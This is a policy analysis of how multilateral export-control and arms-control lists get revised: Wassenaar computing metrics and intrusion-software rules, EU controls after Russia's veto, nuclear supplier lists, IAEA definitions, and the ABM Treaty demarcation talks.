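GAO examined the increases repeatedly and found the reasoning behind them weak. *Export Controls*, a 1998 GAO report, found that the Stanford study lacked evidence for its claim that computers below a certain speed were uncontrollable, and that it did not assess whether countries of concern could use faster computers for military purposes. The study's principal author replied that the government did not have enough data for such an assessment. GAO also found that the separate limits for civilian and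 military buyers required exporters to decide which kind of buyer they were dealing with, which was difficult in China.

In November 1999, GAO gathered some of the missing figures itself. Its report *Computer Export Controls* listed the speeds of computers on sale in 1999 and expected in 2000, and the speeds that supported militarily significant applications.

The most damaging objection, made in December 2000, was that the rules covered individual machines, so a buyer could exceed the performance limit by linking many slower computers that needed no licence. GAO's *Export Controls*, which has the same main title as the 1998 report, called the system ineffective for this reason. In the Stanford test, clustering raises A to the speed of the best network a country can build from ordinary parts. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (Fergusson, 2006), a January 2006 report for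 Congress, included clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers in its definition of a high-performance computer.

GAO nevertheless criticised the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the president's report focused on the availability of such computers and did not fully meet the legal requirements. It did not address the difficulty that countries of concern had had in building machines this fast themselves, which unrestricted exports would now remove. It also omitted the government's inability to monitor how buyers used many of the computers, and the multilateral process used for earlier changes.

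These two positions are compatible. A country that can cluster cheap machines may still find a single fast one easier to use, so a control that can be evaded can still cause some delay. Whether that delay was worth the lost sales depended on military programmes abroad, and neither the Stanford researchers nor the administration had answered that question with evidence. The law required the president to give reasons, but no independent body had to judge them before the limit changed.

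### A new unit

In December 2005 Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance. The new measure counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind that large scientific simulations use. For each processor, the exporter takes the greatest number of such operations per second, R, and multiplies it by a weight, W. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which are designed to work on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The total is

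APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ,

in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The initial limit was 0.75 WT. An ordinary processor that performed four operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second reached 0.01 teraflops, or 0.003 WT after weighting. A computer could contain 250 of them before its export needed a licence.

Members have since raised the limit in several steps, to 29 WT by the late 2010s and 70 WT by the early 2020s. It is now more than 90 times the original figure.

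The weights made the measure better at separating specialised supercomputers from large collections of ordinary processors. But it is poorly suited to artificial intelligence, because developers train models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and operations on these do not count towards the measure. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, can perform about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones. A manufacturer could greatly improve a chip for AI training without bringing a computer any closer to the limit. American rules on AI chips use other measures, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended those rules without waiting for Wassenaar.

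To keep the entry useful, members had to raise the limit on computer speed and also notice when its unit no longer measured what worried them. Raising the limit was easier. Members changed the unit only once in the period when they twice raised the limit almost a hundredfold.

### The entry on intrusion software

The experts have to describe software by what it does, because it has no speed that an exporter can read from a data sheet. In December 2013 the Plenary added an entry on "intrusion software", following a British proposal. Journalists and human rights groups had found European companies selling governments tools to break into dissidents' phones and computers, and the members wanted to require a licence for such sales.

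The experts defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It also had to do one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or modify data on it; or
- change the normal path by which a program runs, so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The entry controlled the systems and software used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing such software. In export law, technology includes know-how, such as technical instructions given by email or in conversation. The entry did not cover intrusion software itself. If it had, a person who travelled abroad with an infected phone might have needed a licence.

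Security researchers objected that the definition also covered their work. To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher often writes a short piece of code that gets past the program's protections and makes it run outside instructions. Explaining that code to the program's maker in another country could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher might then have to wait for a licence while criminals were already using the flaw. The Wikipedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement* names Google and Facebook among the critics. They were concerned about sharing information on threats, the rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws, and penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission.

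The EU put the entry into its list at the end of 2014. The US government published a draft rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. It withdrew the draft and in 2016 asked the other members to renegotiate. It also brought security specialists into its delegation, including Katie Moussouris, who had helped create Microsoft's bug bounty programme. The 2016 Plenary did not settle the main objections.

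Members corrected the entry in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged for responding to cyber incidents or for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting flaws to those who can fix them. They also replaced the broad word "operation" with "command and control", so that the entry targeted the systems from which an attacker directs the software, and exempted certain tools for software updates. The United States put the revised entry into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

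The mistake arose even though experts wrote the text. Government specialists understood the surveillance products they wanted to control, but too few people who did defensive security work took part. Correcting or removing an entry also requires consensus, so the faulty wording stayed on the list for four years. Even the United States could not change it in one cycle. It could only decline to apply the entry at home, which the arrangement allows in practice because it is only politically binding.

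### Russia's veto and the parallel controls

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many Wassenaar members sanctioned Russia and tightened controls on exports to it. Russia was the main country from which they wanted to withhold new technology, but it remained a member and, like every other member, could veto changes to the common list.

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearly review by a Stockholm research institute, reports that several proposed additions failed because Russia vetoed them. Wassenaar negotiations are confidential, so outsiders rely on other members' accounts of who blocked what. Those members then controlled quantum computers, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, advanced computing chips, high-temperature coatings and additive manufacturing (3D printing) outside the Arrangement, which gives a good indication of what the proposals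 covered.

Governments that favoured the additions began to adopt them separately. Spain, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom introduced national controls on emerging technologies in 2023 and 2024. In September 2024 the United States added a similar set and allowed many of the items to be exported without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. This gave other governments a commercial reason to copy the list without a vote in Vienna.

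Because goods move freely within the EU, a company could avoid a national control by sending an item to a member state that did not control it and exporting it from there. More than half of the EU's members had controls beyond the common list, according to a European Parliament research briefing reported in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The Commission warned of an incoherent patchwork of controls. It also believed that separate national decisions left governments exposed to outside pressure, as when the United States extended its controls to older chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML.

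EU law made a common response awkward. The Commission can update the list by delegated act, but for most items only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in international export control groups or by treaty. If the Wassenaar states did not agree on an item, the Commission apparently had no commitment on which to base an update.

On 23 May 2025 the EU member states informed the Commission that all of them had accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) treated these commitments as a sufficient legal basis, although Wassenaar had not put the items on its list. The argument is somewhat strained. The law refers to commitments accepted as members of groups such as Wassenaar, and it is not obvious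 that this includes commitments the group as a whole has failed to adopt. Cyprus, moreover, is not in Wassenaar. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council objected within the two months allowed.

The updated list took effect on 15 November 2025, 176 days after the member states gave their commitments. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the separate "500 series" of entry numbers that the Commission created for these items. Exporters can tell from the number whether a control comes from an international group or from the EU's members alone. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, citing the *Financial Times*, calls the update the first such step without international consensus since the invasion.

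A year later, in September 2026, the Commission again relied on additional commitments by member states to add equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, machines for cleaning single wafers, and more types of computing chip, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The new list took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the export software company AEB. The Commission began updating the list this way to get around a blocked decision, and now does so on the same yearly timetable as the arrangement.

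A veto in Wassenaar therefore keeps an item off the common list but does not stop willing governments from controlling it. Members that do not adopt the same controls can still sell the item, however, and exporters have to follow several lists instead of one. Willing governments can accept this when they control most of the supply, as they do for advanced chipmaking equipment. As with opt-outs, the gap in coverage would matter more in an agreement that depends on mutual restraint.

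### What members still agree on

SIPRI also reports that, despite the deadlock, Wassenaar and the other export control groups, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, continued to make small updates and hold technical discussions in 2025. Russia did not object to any of the updates Wassenaar made.

At the December 2024 Plenary, members adopted new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and their components, and on technology for producing metal alloy powders for advanced 3D printing. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) also lists clarified entries on directed-energy weapons, control systems for submersible vehicles, and a type of coated material used to make semiconductors. Although the new controls covered areas of military interest, the Commission described that year's changes across the export control groups as few, and blamed Russia's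 behaviour.

The Plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 updated and clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed survey equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composite materials. It removed entries on certain temperature sensors and on underwater vision and lighting systems that members no longer considered militarily significant. Unlike the previous year's statement, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) does not single out any newly controlled technology. Members can apparently still agree to maintain and shorten the list, but have much more trouble adding the technologies over which they compete.

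The participating states scheduled the next Plenary for December 2026 in Vienna, with South Korea as chair, to coincide with the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. No report of its outcome had appeared by 5 December 2026.

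## Nuclear export lists and the definitions set by the IAEA Board

Governments control nuclear trade partly through informal export lists, which they revise by consensus, as the Wassenaar members do. There are also legal definitions, which the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can change by majority vote. The IAEA's inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Suppliers have revised their informal lists far more often than the Board has changed its definitions, although the Board's decisions carry more legal weight and its written procedures look simpler.

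### A treaty duty without a list

Article III.2 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids parties to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspection measures). A similar condition covers "equipment or material especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, which means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The treaty does not specify which equipment qualifies. Adding a list by amendment would be very difficult because a majority of all parties would have to approve and ratify it, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party with a seat on the IAEA Board.

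Between 1971 and 1974, 15 states that sold nuclear equipment, or expected to, met informally in Vienna in talks chaired by Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. They wanted a common reading of Article III.2, so that no supplier could win orders by interpreting it more loosely than its competitors.

The group now known as the Zangger Committee created its list without concluding a treaty (Zangger Committee, 2026). In 1972 its members reached consensus on two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment. They accepted these by exchanging notes in which each government undertook to apply them through its own export law. Most members also sent identical letters to the IAEA's Director General, who circulated them to all IAEA members on 3 September 1974. The list became known as the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

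The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints a 1990 history of the committee that describes its understandings as having "no status in international law". They are identically worded promises that governments made individually, not an agreement between them. The legal duty comes only from Article III.2. If a supplier sold a listed item without safeguards, another government would have to argue that the treaty's own words cover the item, and could use the list only as evidence of how suppliers understand those words.

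This weak status also makes the list easier to change. Members call their changes "clarifications", implying that they explain an existing duty, so no parliament has to ratify them. Members added heavy-water plants in 1978. In 1994, their largest expansion up to then added detailed lists of equipment for several methods of enriching uranium. They added a section on uranium conversion in 2000. In November 2025 they narrowed the entry on deuterium and heavy water to cover only exports for use in a nuclear reactor. Every clarification needs consensus among the 39 current members, which include the United States, Russia and China.

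### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its two lists

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven supplier governments began meeting in London the following year to agree on stricter conditions for exports. They also wanted to include France, which had not yet joined the NPT and so was outside the Zangger Committee. Their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines and its own trigger list in 1978 and now has 48 member governments.

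The group was inactive for more than a decade after that. Then inspectors in Iraq discovered a secret weapons programme that had relied on imported industrial equipment, most of which was also used in other industries. The suppliers responded in 1992 with a second list.

| | Trigger List | Dual-Use List |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, such as reactor parts and gas centrifuges | Also useful in other industries, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers |
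| Wording | Illustrative: entries give examples of what the category covers | Definitive: entries give narrow technical limits |
| Main condition for export | A recipient without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities | The exporting government judges the risk of misuse |

The group has to revise definitive entries more often than illustrative ones. A definitive entry gives exporters a clear answer, but a manufacturer can take a product outside its scope by changing one dimension. Officials can apply an illustrative entry to a new design that serves the same purpose, although they may disagree about whether it fits. Since 2004 the guidelines have also included a "catch-all" mechanism, which lets governments stop exports of unlisted items that they believe are meant for a nuclear weapons programme. Like the general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention,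 it reduces the harm from gaps in the list.

The group describes its procedure in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Proposals pass through three bodies:

- The Technical Experts Group examines whether entries are missing, obsolete or badly specified, and makes recommendations.
- The Consultative Group, made up of diplomats and officials, refers questions to the experts and discusses the lists between the yearly meetings.
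- The Plenary, in which all member governments meet once a year, adopts changes by consensus.

The experts can only advise. According to Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, they draft most entries on new technologies and discuss dropping items that have become too widely available to control. Their group meets back to back with the Consultative Group, which meets at least twice a year, so a question about wording can quickly reach the people who negotiate policy. Reitmann adds that some governments send diplomats instead of technical experts, and some do not attend regularly.

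In 2010 the group's members agreed to review both lists from beginning to end. The review took three years and produced 54 amendments, which suggests that the earlier, less regular revisions had left a good deal undone. The 2013 Plenary then set up the Technical Experts Group as a standing body to keep the lists current.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group posts agreed changes on its website after each Plenary. Every three years it sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA, which publishes them as an information circular without assessing or approving them. The group's web page *Guidelines* describes the yearly update as preliminary and leaves each government to decide whether to act on it or wait for the IAEA's publication.

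### What changed between 2023 and 2025

In May 2026 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) told delegates at the NPT review conference that the IAEA had published the 2023, 2024 and 2025 decisions on 21 April. The changes are small and technical.

One of them concerns tubes made of carbon fibre and similar materials. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin-walled cylinder called a rotor, which manufacturers can make from such tubes. The Dual-Use List covered tubes with an inside diameter of 75 to 400 millimetres until July 2023, when members raised the upper limit to 650. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) explains that the 2010–2013 review had already raised the maximum diameter of centrifuges on the Trigger List from 400 to 650 millimetres. So for about ten years, a tube 600 millimetres across was on the Trigger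 List if its maker had designed it as a centrifuge rotor, but the Dual-Use List did not cover a general-purpose composite tube of the same size that could be used for one. Members also removed tubes with walls thicker than 12 millimetres from the entry.

In 2023, members also changed the definition of columns that separate hydrogen isotopes at very low temperatures. They lowered the operating pressure range from 0.5–5 megapascals to 0.1–1 megapascal and set a lower limit on the temperature range, partly to account for new ways of producing heavy water. Under the old wording, a column designed to run at 0.3 megapascals needed no licence.

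In 2025 they made a similar correction to the entry on turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand through a turbine. They lowered the outlet temperatures in the entry to match actual operating temperatures and added helium to the gases it covers.

Experts can settle these questions with measurements and knowledge of the equipment. None of these changes determines which countries may have nuclear technology. The group's meetings are confidential, but it published the old text, the new text and the reason side by side for the 2023 changes, so outsiders can at least check the technical argument.

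Member countries update their national laws at different speeds. The ECJU's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025) announced that Britain would implement a set of the group's changes in spring 2025, including those to the entries on composite tubes and low-temperature columns, which the Plenary had changed nearly two years earlier. A government that waited for the IAEA's publication would have begun updating its law 33 months after the Plenary. During that time, an exporter in one member country could need a licence for a tube that a competitor in another could sell without one.

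### Seven years for the rule on enrichment and reprocessing

The same group also decided by consensus on the conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but took much longer to agree. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both have civilian uses, but a country with either kind of plant can make material for bombs. The 1978 guidelines already contained special conditions for such sales.

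In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse this equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. The proposal would have made a country's rights depend on what it owned in 2004. Governments that wanted to keep the option of building their own plants objected, and members discussed criteria that any country could in principle meet until they reached agreement in June 2011.

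Under the 2011 rule, a recipient must, among other things, have an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than ordinary safeguards do. Brazil, a member of the group, had refused to conclude one, so the final text accepts instead, for now, a regional nuclear accounting system that the IAEA Board has approved, such as the one Brazil and Argentina run together. *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from the London treaty-verification organisation VERTIC, dates the resulting revision of the guidelines to 2011.

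More expert advice would not have shortened these negotiations much, because engineers could describe an enrichment plant but could not decide which governments should have one. In 2008 members also exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all nuclear activities, and they have disagreed ever since about whether to admit it to the group. Neither dispute stopped them from adopting technical changes. This is some evidence that a consensus body can keep a list up to date while it is deadlocked on policy, as long as members do not block technical changes to gain leverage in policy disputes.

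### The Board's power to define nuclear material

The IAEA Board has 35 member states with one vote each. Under the agency's Statute, it decides most questions by a majority of those present and voting, and the nuclear-weapon states have no veto. Article XX of the Statute, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the Board its power over definitions. The article lists the special fissionable materials and then adds any "other fissionable material as the Board of Governors shall from time to time determine". The Board can also extend the definition of source material, which covers natural uranium and thorium.

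The article requires no expert report, waiting period or ratification, so a majority of a Board quorum could add a substance at a single meeting. An amendment to the Statute needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference, which includes all members, and acceptance by two-thirds of the members under their own constitutional procedures.

A Board decision under Article XX has a limited effect on existing inspection agreements. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections through safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Under the standard agreement, if the Board adds a material after the agreement has entered into force, the addition applies only once the state accepts it. The Board can therefore decide alone, by majority vote, what the Statute's term means, but each of these states can keep the new material outside its own inspections. The procedure also covers only kinds of material and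 does not set the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb.

In the late 1990s, the Board had reason to consider using this power. Neptunium-237 and americium build up in reactor fuel, and both can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Countries were separating more of them for research into reducing nuclear waste. *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste*, an article by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE, reports the analyst David Albright's warning that a state without nuclear weapons could accumulate large amounts of these materials beyond the reach of IAEA verification. According to the article, adding them to the definition would take time.

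In September 1999 the IAEA Board decided not to add neptunium and americium to the definition of special fissionable material. It considered the proliferation risk from neptunium much lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and saw practically no risk from americium at the time. Instead, it endorsed a monitoring scheme based on voluntary exchanges of letters. Under the scheme, states give the IAEA information about separated neptunium, including exports, and the agency checks at certain plants whether operators are separating it. The Board also asked the Director General to report if the availability of americium changed.

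The decision was technically defensible because few plants separated these materials and plutonium was a more practical choice for a bomb. The voluntary scheme also gave the IAEA information sooner than asking states one by one to accept a new definition would have. However, a government does not break its safeguards agreement by declining to take part or leaving something out. The statutory definition remained as negotiators had written it in 1956.

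### The annexes to the Additional Protocol

The Board obtained a second power of this kind in May 1997, when it approved the Model Additional Protocol, the template for the Additional Protocols that individual states conclude. The model was a response to the discoveries in Iraq and has two technical annexes. Annex I lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or nuclear-grade graphite, and states must declare the scale of each one every year. Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials whose export they must report every quarter. IAEA analysts compare one state's reported exports with what the recipient has declared, and a mismatch can lead them to undeclared activity.

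Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, reconstruct how negotiators designed the procedure for changing the annexes. Most agreed that the lists would need updating, but they disagreed about who should decide. Some wanted the Board to act alone, others wanted the General Conference to approve changes as well, and some wanted each state to agree for itself. Critics thought the last two options too cumbersome. Belgium suggested a compromise that gave states outside the Board a voice without giving them a veto, and Article 16 of the model follows it:

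1. The Board establishes a working group of experts, which any IAEA member state may join.
2. The group advises the Board on changes to the annexes.
3. The Board decides whether to adopt them.
4. An adopted change takes effect four months later in every Additional Protocol at once, so states do not end up with different reporting duties.

The change needs no ratification. Unlike a decision under Article XX, it also needs no acceptance by individual states, and states cannot opt out of it. Of the procedures described so far, this is formally the strongest and has the shortest wait before a change becomes binding. During the negotiations, delegations disagreed about whether Annex I should cover the production of tritium, which some nuclear weapons contain. The chair used the procedure to settle the dispute, proposing to adopt only the items that everyone accepted and leave the rest for later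 amendment.

By 2023 nobody had formally proposed a change to either annex, according to Goodman and Stern, and there is no sign that the Board has amended them since. The closest attempt was in 2006, when the IAEA's staff, the Secretariat, suggested that a Board committee on strengthening safeguards recommend a working group. *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committee could not agree on any recommendations.

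### How far Annex II has fallen behind

Negotiators copied Annex II from the suppliers' Trigger List to avoid years of argument over a new one. Goodman and Stern say they used the April 1994 version, while Sevini and colleagues say it was the October 1995 version. The accounts probably differ because the list reached Annex II through a voluntary reporting scheme. The Board had updated that scheme's list to the 1994 version and then, in March 1996, added a revised graphite specification from the 1995 version. Either way, the annex describes the nuclear industry of the mid-1990s.

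Meanwhile, the suppliers' guidelines for the Trigger List went from their second revision in 1995 to their 15th in April 2026. Some of those revisions changed policy but not the list, so the count overstates the gap between the list and Annex II. A more informative comparison, by Sevini and colleagues, lists ten additions the suppliers made between 1997 and 2019 that are missing from Annex II.

| Year | Added to the Trigger List |
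|---|---|
| 1997 | Reactor internals; heat exchangers; neutron detectors; complete systems for upgrading heavy water |
| 2000 | Systems for converting uranium dioxide to uranium tetrachloride |
| 2007 | Special shut-off and control valves for enrichment plants |
| 2013 | External thermal shields for reactors; neutron measurement systems for reprocessing; solidification or liquefaction stations for enrichment; ammonia converters for heavy-water production |

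Existing entries have diverged as well. Suppliers raised the maximum diameter of a centrifuge in the 2010–2013 review, but Annex II still has the old limit of 400 millimetres. A rotor tube 500 millimetres across therefore fits the suppliers' description but not the annex's. The exporter's government would have to apply the group's export conditions to the tube, but could read the annex as not requiring a report to the IAEA.

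Copying the current Trigger List would close only part of the gap. *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2023) presents 12 cases from a study of 38 technologies that the annexes do not cover, or cover poorly. Only five of the 12 are among the suppliers' ten additions. Others include electrorefiners, which some advanced reprocessing methods use, and accelerator-driven systems that could produce nuclear material. The entry on reactor coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has since changed, so a state that follows the entry literally may report too much or too little. Mayhew also thinks experts might delete items such as nuclear-grade graphite, which has become so much easier to obtain that reports on it may no longer help the IAEA.

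The harm from this delay is uncertain. The main safeguards agreements describe duties in general terms that fit any reactor or fuel, so nuclear material stays under inspection even if equipment is missing from the annex. But the IAEA loses information about trade that could reveal an undeclared plant. Goodman and Stern suggest asking supplier governments whether the old list leaves significant gaps, which implies that nobody has yet studied the gaps in detail.

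### Why the Board has used its power less

The legal effect of Article 16 makes it attractive but also gives governments a reason for caution. A change would place new reporting duties on every state with an Additional Protocol within four months, including states that neither sat on the Board nor wanted the change. Sevini and colleagues note that some resistance may come from fear of having to rewrite national law. By contrast, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group make only a political commitment when they agree to a new entry and can choose when to implement it, so they can accept small changes without much risk.

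The suppliers' group consists of governments that already accept the need for export controls, whereas the IAEA includes many countries that mainly import nuclear technology. Some of these importers have long complained that the suppliers' rules hold back their development. Since Annex II came from the suppliers' list, updating it can look like an attempt to impose new supplier rules on everyone. Mayhew points out that this is a misunderstanding, because the annexes require reports and do not restrict any sale, but expects any working group would have to deal with it.

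Nobody is responsible for starting the process of amending the Board's definitions. According to Sevini and colleagues, the Secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to move first. The suppliers meet every year with list changes on the agenda and have a standing group of experts to prepare them, but the Board agreed to create a working group only when someone proposes an amendment. A government that wants an amendment therefore has to raise the question of whether to begin at all. Mayhew warns that if the provision goes unused for long enough, invoking it will itself become a political act, and Goodman and Stern observe that people already see the simplified process as a significant hurdle.

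The working groups' procedure also weakens the majority rule. When the Board approved the protocol, it confirmed that the groups would follow the Board's "established practice", which Goodman and Stern take to mean consensus unless the participants decide otherwise. The Board could outvote a minority afterwards, but it would then be imposing a contested list on states whose cooperation the inspectors need.

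Informal lists do not necessarily work better than legal powers, since the two sets of lists serve different purposes and the suppliers' own lists needed a three-year overhaul after a period of neglect. But the Board updated the voluntary reporting scheme twice, in December 1994 and March 1996, using much the same equipment list and acting on proposals from the Secretariat. It stopped once the binding version existed, which suggests that the binding effect and the lack of anyone regularly proposing updates mattered more than any difficulty in the technical work.

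Most suggestions for reviving Article 16 therefore concern steps to take before anyone invokes it. Sevini and colleagues propose informal talks between the Secretariat and the main technology-holding states, then a briefing for all members, and the formal working group near the end. Mayhew recommends that the Board review the annexes regularly, whether or not it expects to change them, so that a review no longer signals a political campaign. Goodman and Stern suggest returning to the voluntary scheme, whose list the Board can update without giving any state a new legal duty, as a step towards amending Annex II.

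## Two-party commissions in American arms treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, set up commissions in which officials of the two governments met in private to discuss compliance, definitions and procedures under their nuclear arms treaties. Each government had a veto, with no third member to break a tie and no agency like the IAEA to help interpret the treaties. Two of these commissions were the Standing Consultative Commission of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Bilateral Consultative Commission of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. They are a close precedent for a proposed US–China council on AI.

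### What the ABM Treaty's commission could do

The ABM Treaty limited defences against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range missiles each country could fire at the other. Both governments expected that if one defended its whole territory, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. The treaty therefore allowed each country only two defended areas, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area per country.

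Article XIII let the commission "consider" questions about compliance, changes in the strategic situation and proposals for amendments. The commission could "agree" only on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling prohibited systems. Amendments needed ratification, and the treaty had no shorter procedure for technical changes. According to NTI, the two countries also had to use the commission to discuss limits on any future defences based on other physical principles, such as lasers.

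In practice, the commission also interpreted the treaty. Article VI forbade each country to give other kinds of missile the capability to counter strategic missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode". Without this rule, a country could have built a missile defence and called it an air defence. The treaty did not define "in an ABM mode", so in 1978 the two countries agreed on criteria, which each government then applied to its own tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), a report for the US Congress, notes that the criteria were still classified more than 20 years later. American officials also used a simpler screen, looking more closely at any test against a target faster than 2 kilometres per second (km/s) or at an altitude above 40 kilometres.

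The commission was less useful when one side broke the treaty. The Soviet Union violated it by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the dispute lasted through the 1980s. Ford (2010), in *"New START" and Missile Defense*, recounts that American officials kept raising the radar in the commission. Soviet officials denied the breach and insisted that the commission was the only proper place to discuss it. The Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar only shortly before the Berlin Wall fell.

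### How the meaning of "strategic" went out of date

The treaty did not define "strategic ballistic missile" either. In 1972 the negotiators understood the term to mean the missiles limited by an agreement on offensive weapons signed at the same time. These included a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres, because a submarine could carry it close to the American coast.

By the 1990s both countries had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles, while other countries had developed theatre missiles (weapons for regional wars) with much longer ranges. China's CSS-2 could fly 3,500 kilometres. If 1,400 kilometres still marked the boundary, the ABM Treaty would restrict a defence against the CSS-2, even one with little chance of stopping a modern strategic missile. The United States wanted such defences, especially after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and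 at allied forces in Saudi Arabia in 1991.

The Clinton administration opened talks in 1993 on drawing a clearer boundary, which diplomats called demarcation. It proposed that the treaty should cover an interceptor only if it had been shown to be able to destroy a target travelling faster than 5 km/s. The CSS-2 reached about 5 km/s and modern strategic missiles at least 7 km/s, so this limit would have separated the two.

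Russia wanted to bring the more advanced American systems under the treaty. It feared that the United States could place theatre defences where they would intercept Russian strategic missiles, weakening Russia's ability to retaliate. It therefore proposed a lower target speed of 3 km/s and the same speed limit for the interceptor. It also wanted to count untested capabilities and to restrict the number, location and radar power of theatre defences.

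The limit on interceptor speed caused the most trouble. The US Army's most advanced interceptor flew at about 2.8 km/s and would have complied with a limit of 3 km/s. But agreeing to that limit would have meant giving up two designs that the US Navy was considering, which would have reached between 4 and 4.8 km/s.

### The numbers agreed in 1997

In November 1995 the two sides agreed on how to treat interceptors slower than 3 km/s, but they remained deadlocked over faster ones through the end of 1996. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin resolved the issue at their Helsinki summit in March 1997. Their joint statement, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), contains the main terms for faster interceptors. The commissioners signed the final texts on 26 September 1997, nearly four years after the talks began. Officials from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also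 signed, because a separate memorandum made their countries, along with Russia, successors to the Soviet Union under the treaty.

| | First US proposal | First Russian proposal | 1997, slower interceptors | 1997, faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | No limit | 3 km/s | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s, no upper limit |
| Target speed in tests | 5 km/s | 3 km/s | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
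| Target range in tests | No limit | 3,500 km | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| When the ABM Treaty applies | After a test against a faster target | If the system has the capability, tested or not | Not if tests stay within these figures | Each country judges its own systems |

Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), an interceptor slower than 3 km/s was automatically outside the ABM Treaty if its tests stayed within the agreed figures. The final texts did not ban faster interceptors, but governments still had to assess them under the secret 1978 criteria, which the statement left unchanged.

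The United States thus avoided a cap on speed, and the administration said all six of its main theatre defence programmes could continue. Russia obtained a ban on space-based interceptors, yearly exchanges of information about theatre defences, and a mutual promise not to deploy these defences in a way that posed a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces.

Some arms control analysts thought the new rules were too loose. An interceptor that can hit a target at 5 km/s might still have a significant capability against a strategic missile at 7 km/s, because interceptors do not abruptly stop working at higher speeds. The analysts also pointed out that the 1972 treaty forbade giving even one interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile. A "realistic threat", by contrast, depended on whether a whole defence could stop enough missiles to undermine the other side's deterrent.

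### The Senate's claim to approve the change

The US Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate before the president can ratify a treaty or an amendment to one. The Clinton administration initially described the talks as an effort to "clarify" the ABM Treaty, and a clarification would not have required a vote. Congress disagreed, and provided in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1995 that an agreement substantively modifying the treaty would not bind the United States without the Senate's consent.

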